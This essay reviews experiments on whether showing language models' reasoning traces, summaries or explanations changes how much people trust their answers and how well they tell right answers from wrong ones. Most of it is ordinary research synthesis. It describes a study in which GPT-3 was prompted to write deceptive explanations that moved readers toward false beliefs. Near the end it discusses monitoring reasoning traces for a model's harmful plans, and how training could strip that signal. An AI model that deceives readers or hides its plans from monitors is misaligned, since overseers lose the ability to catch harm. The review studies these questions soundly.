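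A smaller experiment also found no effect of length on trust. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked 80 people to check a model's solutions to four mathematical word problems, two of which were wrong. Some saw an ordinary chain of thought, and others saw a version about three times as long, divided into steps they could check one at a time. People found the longer version easier to use and more useful, but their trust was almost the same (6.13 out of 7, compared with 6.03). They judged 62% of the solutions correctly with the longer version and 68% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

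Both groups saw reasoning, so this null result doesn't show whether hiding it would affect trust. The ratings were also too high to rise much. People rated their trust in a model above 6 out of 7 after it had got half of its problems wrong, presumably because they had missed many of its mistakes.

### When trust and behaviour differ

A display can also change how people rate a model without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that lets people ask a model about research papers and links the claims in its answers to the evidence for them. In a test, 26 people rated their trust in the model 0.44 standard deviations lower with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they did not rely on its answers significantly less. The paper suggests that some people didn't correct answers they doubted because they lacked time.

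The kind of explanation that raises trust may depend on the question. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to judge pairs of answers from a system that searches documents before it responds, first without an explanation and then with one. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. Some also dismissed explanations on topics they felt they already understood.

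The evidence on when to show reasoning is mixed. Sun and colleagues compared showing it with the answer, after a short delay, and at the press of a button, and found no significant difference in trust. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025), in *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*, compared automatic explanations with explanations on request in an experiment with 96 people. Explanations on request took less mental effort, and people who had spent less effort trusted the assistant more and did better at the task. Unwanted text may bother someone analysing data more than someone reading one short answer. The link between effort and trust could also run the other way, since people who trust an assistant may not work as hard at checking it.

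Showing a model's reasoning can help users even if it doesn't increase their trust. *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display* (Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche, 2025) reports an experiment with 84 people in which seeing a data assistant's chain of thought helped users understand the data accurately.

Greater confidence may also be justified. In a small test in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. An explanation that reveals the answer would improve both whenever the model was right, so the gains may depend on how often the model was right on these questions. By contrast, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that reasoning traces made people more likely to accept answers whether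 they were right or wrong.

### Why reasoning might persuade people

People may take visible reasoning as a sign of effort. In the study by Cox and colleagues, participants in both "thinking" groups said the chatbot seemed to be working on their problem. If the appearance of effort is what persuades people, a progress bar shown for the same length of time as the reasoning should work about as well. The hiring experiment counts against the simplest version of this idea. People who saw no reasoning waited as long as those who read one paragraph but agreed with the AI less. People who read three paragraphs waited longest but agreed no more than those who read one.

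Another possibility is that people respond to the form of a reason, as they may have done with the placebic explanations in the nutrition app. Researchers could test this by keeping the length and tone of a model's reasoning but replacing each reason with a restatement of the answer. If agreement stayed as high, that would mean the content of the reasons was not what persuaded people. A drop would mean that people were at least partly following the argument. The lower acceptance of flawed reasoning in Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that they do follow it to some extent.

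Reasoning may also direct people's attention to whatever it mentions. The hiring assistant wrote only about education and experience, because it had no other information. Someone who had just read three paragraphs about those two scores may have given less thought to personality, even though she knew the AI had left it out. Fernbach and his colleagues explain the weak evidence effect in a similar way.

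The researchers could easily test this explanation by adding a sentence to the reasoning in which the model says that it has no information about personality and that the score might change its decision. If the problem is attention, agreement should fall back towards the level among people who saw no reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang similarly suggest that future systems ask users what they know before settling on a recommendation. For example, a chatbot that advised a patient against ibuprofen could ask whether she still takes her blood pressure tablets, in case a long passage about kidneys makes her forget to mention that she stopped last month.

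## Does displayed reasoning help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Trusting a model more helps a reader only if she accepts more of its right answers or fewer of its wrong ones. Researchers doubted that explanations achieve this even before chatbots began to display their reasoning. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations whether or not the system was right, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recount in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Explanations in that earlier research often highlighted parts of an image or scored how much each piece of information affected the system's output. Language models explain themselves in ordinary prose, which gives readers more to check but may also persuade them more easily.

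In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to language models' explanations of their answers to general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues, the explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. A reader who doesn't know the subject can still notice that two statements conflict and that at least one must be false. A company that tidies a model's reasoning before displaying it may remove contradictions that would have warned readers.

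### Judging answers to hard exam problems

Palod and colleagues wanted to test readers who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and lost 25 cents of a $2 bonus for every mistake.

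Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw DeepSeek-R1's full trace, a summary of the trace by another model, a one-sided explanation, or arguments for and against the answer. To produce the one-sided explanations, the researchers gave a second DeepSeek model the answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
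|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In the paper's results, people who saw traces accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanations raised acceptance of both, and the rise for wrong answers was just 4 points. The results for traces therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces and one-sided explanations raised acceptance "regardless of their correctness".

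The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. If a reader accepts a share *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, and there are equal numbers of each, then

false trust = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

By this measure, the people who saw only answers did worst, at 47%. The figure was 42% with traces and 44% with one-sided explanations.

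The researchers' statistical tests don't settle the matter, because they compared every group with the one that saw arguments for and against, and never compared traces with answers alone. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements. If we treat these as independent, the 15-point rise in right answers accepted has a standard error of about 7 points, and the 15-point rise in discrimination about 10. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since each person made eight judgements. The experiment is therefore too small to show that traces improve discrimination, or to rule out a 10-point rise in wrong answers accepted, though it gives no evidence of such a rise.

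After each judgement, people said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 57% of the traces, even though a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after the answers had been given.

These ratings also suggest that confusing traces might help, by making readers rightly suspicious of the answer. The paper's percentages imply that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. So people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, but did much better when they found it unhelpful. However, some people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

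### Arguments for and against

For the last group, the researchers asked a model for two passages of up to 250 words, one on why the answer might be correct and one on why it might not. They compare this to asking reviewers of a scientific paper to list its strengths and weaknesses for an editor to weigh.

This group accepted 57% of the answers, the same as the group that saw only answers, but accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. The informative explanations in the earlier chatbot example had the same effect. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only format that improved people's judgement. But it was no better than traces at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the evidence that it beat answers alone is weak. One of their tests found a significant difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.032), but it would not remain significant after a standard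 correction for the 12 tests they ran on people's judgements. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, the gain was 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

Arguments against an answer may also contain little useful information. In the paper's example, the model has correctly worked out an integral. The argument against its answer lists mistakes anyone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step or forgetting to halve a result, but offers no evidence that the model made them. A reader who can't do the integral would learn only that it is easy to get wrong.

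Which format is better also depends on how often the model is right. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, and 90% of the model's answers were right, 72% of their verdicts would be correct with traces and 66% with arguments for and against. If only 20% of its answers were right, 52% would be correct with traces and 56% with arguments for and against, because doubts are more useful when there are more mistakes to catch. In practice, people would probably change how readily they accepted answers once they learned how reliable the model was.

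### Solving problems with a model's help

Most people consult a chatbot to answer a question of their own, not to grade its work. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of use by giving 559 people ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once about each problem before choosing their own answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models scored 5 out of 10, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored about 5.

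| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

All three groups did better than the models alone, so people were not simply copying the models' answers. Summaries raised trust but left scores about the same. Full traces also raised trust, yet people who saw them scored 0.72 points lower than those who saw only answers.

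The traces may not have caused this drop. GPT-5, which the other two groups used, doesn't reveal its full trace, so the researchers gave the full-trace group a much smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but participants could also ask unlimited follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have given worse replies. Its wrong answers may also have sounded more convincing than GPT-5's, or its right answers less convincing.

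The full-trace group also had to press a button after reading the trace to see the model's answer, which the other groups saw automatically. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped people by giving them a chance to think first, in which case the traces did even more harm than the scores indicate. But people could move on without pressing it, and anyone who did would have had to find the model's answer in a long trace or guess it.

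Comparing summaries with answers alone is fairer because both groups used GPT-5. It suggests a summary can make people trust a model more without helping them use it better. People who saw summaries also took longer, averaging 59 minutes compared with 43, though they spent part of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

Participants' comments show that they used the model's reasoning in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35% treated the model as their main source of answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% used the trace to guide them through the problem. Only 21% said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's reasoning. About 10% found the traces a burden, and one asked the model to "dumb it down". In the summary group, 29% compared their own answer with the model's reasoning, and 28% relied mainly on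 the model.

### Overestimating one's own performance

Participants thought they had solved about eight of the ten problems, whatever they were shown. The researchers promised them an extra 40p for estimating their score exactly, but their estimates barely correlated with their actual scores (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10).

The full-trace group overestimated its score by 2.44 points, the summary group by 1.96 and the answer-only group by 1.74. The full-trace group's overestimate was the largest because it scored lower, not because it thought it had done better, so the doubts about what lowered its scores apply to this result too.

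Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer, and measured how well this matched their results with the Brier score. With confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is the average over all the problems of

(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 80% confident gets 0.04 if she is right and 0.64 if she is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The averages were 0.289 with answers only, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces. On average, then, people in every group would have done better on this measure by saying 50% every time.

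On average, people were about 5 to 7 points out of 100 more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. This difference was no larger when they could see the model's reasoning, so the reasoning did not help them notice which answers were doubtful.

People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others. People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting also overestimated more. Fernandes and colleagues think a smooth and enjoyable exchange made people feel they had done well. Viewers of the smooth talk on calico cats similarly expected to remember more of it than they did. But the researchers didn't control how much people enjoyed the exchange, and people may have enjoyed it more because they thought they were doing well.

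### Finding planted errors

Readers can sometimes find a mistake when someone asks them to look for one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of the reasoning affects how well they do so. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They planted one error in some of the solutions, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise. Fifty people recruited in university classes each looked for errors in six solutions to the same problem, one in each format.

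| Format | Preferred overall | Planted errors located | False alarms in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Most common result of five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

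In a study by Lim and colleagues, people most often preferred a plan followed by a solution, but this format was one of the worst for locating errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning was the best for locating errors and produced the fewest false alarms. The researchers conclude that people prefer more structured formats even though simpler ones help them more.

The evidence for a mismatch is weaker than this suggests. Only two more people preferred the plan (13) than the plain steps (11). Sixteen people said the plain steps made errors easiest to detect, more than chose any other format. Participants also gave the plain steps the highest average rating, 4.04 out of 5, for how far they would rely on the reasoning. They judged the series of smaller questions less accurately. They chose it most often for locating errors and for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms.

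Each person judged each format only once in this task, so a few people could account for the differences in false alarms. The comparison of how often people located errors is also slightly uneven, because on the factual problems the researchers could plant errors cleanly in only two formats, the template and the series of smaller questions. The template's poor result may partly reflect errors that were harder to find.

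These readers also had advantages a chatbot user lacks. They knew there might be an error, the solutions averaged only about four steps, and they could notice a planted error by comparing two versions of a solution. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and others in which people found answers with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as answers with faithful ones when they saw each explanation on its own, as a chatbot user usually does.

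### Explanations for false claims

A model that has reached a wrong answer can still write a fluent case for it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied how well such cases persuade people. Each of 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then change the rating. Some people saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation. The researchers had GPT-3 write each explanation by giving it either "This is true because" or "This is false because" to complete. Everyone saw a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

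Even without an explanation, false verdicts raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. In both cases, the verdict accounted for about 70% of the total effect.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is, but there may be a simpler reason. Suppose a reader correctly rates a true headline at 4. An honest explanation can raise her rating by only 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3. If people's first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations could move them further.

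Deceptive explanations persuaded readers less when the logic was invalid. For example, suppose a reader sees a model's false claim that a mayor has resigned, with her unpopularity given as evidence. The reader can tell that an unpopular mayor hasn't necessarily resigned. If the evidence is instead that she announced her resignation on Tuesday, the logic is valid, and the reader would have to check the news to find that she made no such announcement.

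People who did well on a short test of problems with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem, were not clearly better at resisting the deceptive feedback. Models newer than GPT-3 probably write explanations with fewer logical gaps for readers to notice.

### What readers could do without the reasoning

In most of these experiments, explanations written to defend an answer made people more likely to accept it when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, and Danry and colleagues found that deceptive ones increased belief in false headlines. In the exam experiment, people accepted slightly more wrong answers with a one-sided explanation than without one, though that difference could easily be chance. Readers did better when they could see a fault for themselves, such as a contradiction, a bad inference or a wrong step in a short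 calculation.

The results for full traces conflict. In the exam experiment, people who saw traces judged 60.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who saw only answers. In the law-school experiment, people who saw traces did worse. Chance or the change of model could explain the difference, but so could participants' ability to solve the problems themselves. The exam problems required science and mathematics that most participants didn't know well enough, so with answers alone they did little better than guessing. The law-school problems required no specialist knowledge, so participants could work on them unaided, and reading a long trace may have replaced thinking they would otherwise have done.

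Palod and colleagues have some evidence on this, because before each judgement they asked people whether they could solve the problem. The table gives the share of judgements that were correct.

| | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided explanation | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it given more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
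| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer judged best without any reasoning, and worse with a trace or with arguments for and against. People who didn't know the answer did better with every kind of reasoning than with none. This fits the idea that reasoning helps readers who have little else to go on and can distract those who already know the answer. However, each figure covers only part of a group's roughly 200 judgements, so the differences are uncertain. People who claimed to know the answer also had to write it down before seeing the model's, which gave them something to compare it with.

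Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, as Lim and colleagues note. The results for planted errors fit this view, since most people could check four short steps. The results for exam problems seem not to fit it, because participants who could not solve a problem still judged answers somewhat better with a trace. They may have been responding to signs of hesitation in the trace. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain remarks such as "But wait" and often go back over a step, and they may do this more on problems that are hard for the model. A reader who can't follow the mathematics could still notice these signs, but they would mislead her whenever a trace reached a wrong answer without them.

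## Which human grounds for trusting an explainer carry over to a model?

Some readers of DeepSeek-R1's traces may have rejected wrong answers to exam problems because the traces seemed hesitant. When a person hesitates, it usually means that she has doubts. Listeners pick up many such habits from dealing with other people, and the habits may mislead them about models. There are at least five reasons to trust an answer more when a person explains it:

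1. The listener can check the steps.
2. Good reasons are hard to produce without knowing the subject.
3. The speaker is answerable for the reasons he gives.
4. His reasons help to predict what he will do next.
5. The listener can fill the gaps in his account by assuming that he thinks much as she does.

A chatbot's explanation could fail on some of these grounds and still deserve trust on others.

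### Checking the steps

People's ability to check an explanation against what they already know is the ground for trust that carries over best to a model. A patient can check advice about ibuprofen this way whether it comes from her doctor or a chatbot.

However, a mistake in a model's trace is weaker evidence against its answer than a mistake in a person's working. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, review several experiments on this, many of them their own. In one, they checked by computer the traces of maze-solving models like Stechly's. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the route was right, especially in mazes unlike those in the training data. Further training that rewarded correct routes improved the routes but not necessarily the traces. In another experiment, models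 that had learned to answer questions about a passage often gave the right answer after an incorrect trace.

Correct traces sometimes came before wrong answers too. Checking a trace is still worthwhile, because an answer that follows from sound steps must be right, but the reader also has to check that the answer does follow. People rarely have to do this with one another, because someone who has just worked out that a bill comes to £40 doesn't usually ask for £50.

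Kambhampati and colleagues would rather people checked the answer itself, or had suitable software check it. This is good advice for a maze, since anyone can trace the route. The patient can't test a painkiller that way unless she takes it. But she can look up the claim about kidneys, which she might not have thought to do if the chatbot had given only its advice.

Researchers could find out how much a faulty trace should count against an answer by comparing how often commercial models are wrong after faulty traces and after sound ones. The maze models had unusual training, so their results may not apply to commercial models. Checking traces also takes patience, since DeepSeek-R1's often run to pages even for simple problems, according to Kambhampati and colleagues.

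### Good reasons as a sign of knowledge

A doctor who can describe what ibuprofen does to the kidneys has probably studied the subject. Somebody who was bluffing would find it hard to invent the details. A good explanation is therefore evidence that the advice is right, even for a listener who can't check it. How strong the evidence is depends on how often wrong answers come with equally good explanations:

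odds after hearing the explanation = odds before × (share of right answers with a good explanation / share of wrong answers with one)

Suppose a listener thinks an adviser is as likely to be right as wrong. If the adviser gives good explanations for 80% of his right answers and 20% of his wrong ones, a good explanation raises the probability that he is right from 50% to 80%. If he could explain 70% of his wrong answers equally well, the probability would rise only to 53%.

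Language models are probably more like the second adviser, because they learn from huge numbers of human explanations and can write one for almost any answer. In the exam experiment, one-sided explanations were only somewhat less convincing for wrong answers than for right ones. Experts could measure this difference better by rating a model's explanations without knowing which answers were right.

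Kambhampati and colleagues criticise DeepSeek for emphasising an "aha moment" in R1's traces. A person says "aha" when something has just changed in her mind. They argue that a model has no such internal state to change, and that its next step differs only because the text now contains one more word.

This shows that a model can write "aha" without having had an insight, but the word could still be informative. A model processes all its earlier text at every step, so it might generate "aha" because it has detected a mistake in that text. Researchers could test this by planting errors in traces and checking whether such words appear more often after the errors than after sound steps.

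A long trace is another doubtful sign of reasoning. DeepSeek took the growing length of R1's traces during training as evidence that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the training method itself favours long traces, because it divides the reward for a right answer equally among the tokens. They also gave a model trained on complicated mazes a grid with no walls. It often produced extremely long traces and failed to find a path to the goal.

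Clear explanations may also be a poor sign of competence. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about which facts in a passage were true at the same time. They used four kinds of reasoning text: DeepSeek-R1's traces, another model's summaries of those traces, that second model's explanations of the answers, and correct derivations written by a simple program. R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The researchers then had 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, rate five examples each.

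| | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found the most useful training text the hardest to follow, and the program's derivations, which they found clearest, were among the least useful for training. This suggests that developers who select traces for accuracy can't count on getting clarity as well. It doesn't mean that a clear trace is more likely to end in a wrong answer, because the experiment tested what small models learn from another model's text. R1's traces may have helped partly because they were longer.

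### Answering for the reasons

If the doctor's reason proves false, the patient can complain. The doctor could lose his reputation or his licence, so he has a motive to be careful about what he tells her. A chatbot has no reputation or licence to lose. It may apologise when she points out a mistake, but it loses nothing by doing so, and the next conversation may start without any record of this one.

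The organisation that uses a model can still be answerable for it. An article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog recommends that public agencies explain decisions to the same standard whether or not they used AI. The agency then remains fully responsible for the decision, and the person affected can question it in ordinary language.

That person can hold the agency to its stated reason, as the loan applicant could hold the bank manager to his, even if a model made the recommendation for some other reason. But the official who signs the decision can vouch only for reasons he could check. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* proposes keeping a person in the loop and giving that person explanations in the form of reasons. This would help only if the official examined the reasons critically, but in the hiring experiment, people went along with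 the model slightly more often when they saw its reasoning.

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has no official to write to, but she might be able to hold the chatbot's company responsible, depending on the law and the company's terms. It would help to know how often companies correct false explanations after complaints, and whether explanations are more accurate where companies are liable for them.

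### Predicting what the explainer will do next

If a manager says that she rejected a candidate for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to reject the next inexperienced candidate too. Her reason may misreport how she made the decision, since people in the card-trick experiments sincerely gave reasons for choices they had never made. But it can still be a good guide to her next decision, because giving a reason often changes what people do afterwards, as Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. Once the manager has said that experience matters, she has committed herself to acting as if it does, an effect philosophers call mindshaping.

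Peters is writing about AI systems in which one program makes decisions and another explains them. LIME, a well-known explainer, makes small changes to a case, measures how the decision changes, and lists the factors that seem to matter. For a diagnosis, the list might be "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". The diagnosing program doesn't regulate itself to fit this list, so the list doesn't affect the next patient's diagnosis.

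Chatbots are a less clear case because a chatbot's explanation stays in the conversation and partly shapes everything it generates afterwards. If it writes that it rejected a candidate for lack of experience, that sentence may well lead it to treat the next candidate the same way. In a new conversation, the sentence is usually gone, and writing it hasn't changed the model. The chatbot's stated reasons could therefore be a fair guide to its later behavior in the same conversation but a poor one in new conversations.

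Researchers could test this by asking a chatbot to decide a case and explain its decision, then giving it new cases to which the reason applies, some in the same conversation and some in new ones. They could run the same test on people, over an afternoon and over a month. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and the comparison would help show how often they are.

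People also predict behaviour from signs of character, such as whether someone considered the downsides for themselves before helping. That makes sense when the helper has temptations, but it is unclear what would tempt a chatbot.

### Filling the gaps

Every explanation leaves out some steps. When a doctor recommends paracetamol "because of your blood pressure", the patient may assume he thought about her tablets, because she would have in his place.

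People seem to rely on this even when they have no explanation. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked some people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending, a recruiter evaluates video interviews or a radiologist reads a scan. Others rated their understanding of an algorithm that does the same job. Half of each group had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating. About 400 people took part for each job.

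| | Human, without explaining first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, without explaining first | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Evaluating interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People thought they understood the humans much better than the algorithms, but most of that advantage disappeared once they had tried to explain. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. In one experiment, they told some people that judging a defendant's risk is easy for ordinary people and told others that it is hard. After trying to explain, people in the "easy" group lowered their ratings of how well they understood the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 points in the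 "hard" group. Their ratings for the algorithm fell by about the same amount in both groups. In another experiment, asking people to describe how they differed from a radiologist reduced the drop in their rated understanding of the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36.

These ratings measure only how much people think they understand. People could know something useful about judges without being able to put it into words. Even after explaining, participants also rated their understanding of the recruiter higher than their understanding of the algorithm. But the results suggest that people are too confident in their understanding of others because they assume other people's minds are like their own. A chatbot that writes "hmm, let me think" may encourage the same assumption, although Bonezzi and colleagues didn't test this.

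Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell how the parts of a trace depend on one another. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and another open-weight model, Qwen3, had generated for easy arithmetic problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. In their notation, sentence *s*ᶜ influences a later sentence *s*ₜ if

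*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*ᶜ)

where *M* is the model's next sentence, *q* is the problem and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output, so only the deletion could cause a change.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Only one of the four would change the target if removed, and participants had to identify it. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the changed target. Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background. The most popular answer was correct for only about 40% of the questions.

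In one problem, about a man who runs several 60-metre sprints a week, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model would have started planning what to work out. A reader might instead choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

The example also shows a limit of the test. The problem itself stated the distance, so it made no difference when the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. A reader who chose that sentence would have been wrong about what the model would write next, but might still have followed the arithmetic. The test shows that people are bad at predicting how a model uses its text, which matters more for understanding how the model works than for checking its argument.

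Accuracy also differed between the models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3, which is below chance. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not between questions, so the gap may reflect the particular questions more than the models.

A comparison with human reasoning is also missing. Researchers could delete a sentence from someone's unfinished notes on a problem, ask other people to continue the notes, and test whether readers can predict which deletions change the next line. If readers scored 29% on this test too, assuming a shared way of thinking would be no worse for models than for people.

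### Whether to call it thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking". They say that the names are wishful, make users too confident and send researchers looking for meaning that may not be there. They accept that the text improves answers, and suggest a different way of understanding how. For a task *T*, some added text *A* may make the model more likely to succeed:

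P(model solves *T*, given *T* and *A*) > P(model solves *T*, given *T* alone)

This condition doesn't require *A* to make sense to a reader, so *A* could be a clear argument or a row of dots. They accept that parts of a trace may make sense, but say this may be accidental and users shouldn't rely on it. Whether a trace makes sense can also depend on the developer's choices. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and DeepSeek gave the released model extra training to reduce this.

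Their evidence that the names do harm is weaker than their evidence about mazes. They cite the exam experiment as showing that traces made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but its published figures don't support this. The experiment also didn't vary the name. To test the effect of the name, an experimenter could show everyone the same text, labeled "thinking" for some and "working text" for others, and compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

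Levy and colleagues, whose paper compares a trace to notes on a whiteboard, take a position in between. They say the text is an important part of the process that leads to the answer and can sometimes be read as a logical argument, but is not a faithful explanation of that process. They also find the term "scratchpad" misleading, because a person's scratchpad only supplements her memory, whereas the text is the only memory a model has.

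Korbak and his co-authors, who want to monitor traces for harmful plans, treat the traces as imperfect but useful evidence. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the paper about Stechly's maze experiments, calls it unwise to rely on traces for monitoring in safety-critical settings without better evidence that they correspond to a model's internal computations. But METR's tests with complicated clues suggest that a trace may reveal a plan that requires written steps, even if the trace isn't a complete account of those computations.

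The disagreement affects how developers should train models. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers optimise traces purely for accuracy, even if the text stopped looking like language. If Korbak and his co-authors are right, doing so could remove one of the few ways to notice a harmful plan before a model carries it out.

### Asking more of machines than of people

Complaints about opaque AI decisions often assume that human decisions are easier to understand. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that this has produced a double standard. Judges and loan officers rely on hunches they can't describe and are often mistaken about their own motives, yet people accept a few sentences of explanation from them. Some proposals would require much more of machines. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee said that systems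 with a substantial impact on people's lives should not be deployed unless they could fully explain their decisions, even if that delayed the use of some neural networks.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone can explain a chess computer's move by the physics of its circuits, by the design of its program, or by treating the computer as if it wanted to win and believed its queen was in danger. People usually explain one another's decisions in terms of beliefs and desires, and Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should usually be enough for machines.

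Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise. One reason to doubt it is that if a judge and a program are both hard to understand, a defendant might reasonably want better explanations from both. Bonezzi and colleagues' results support the suspicion that people overrate how well they understand human decision-makers, but the same results could equally be a reason to ask judges for better explanations.

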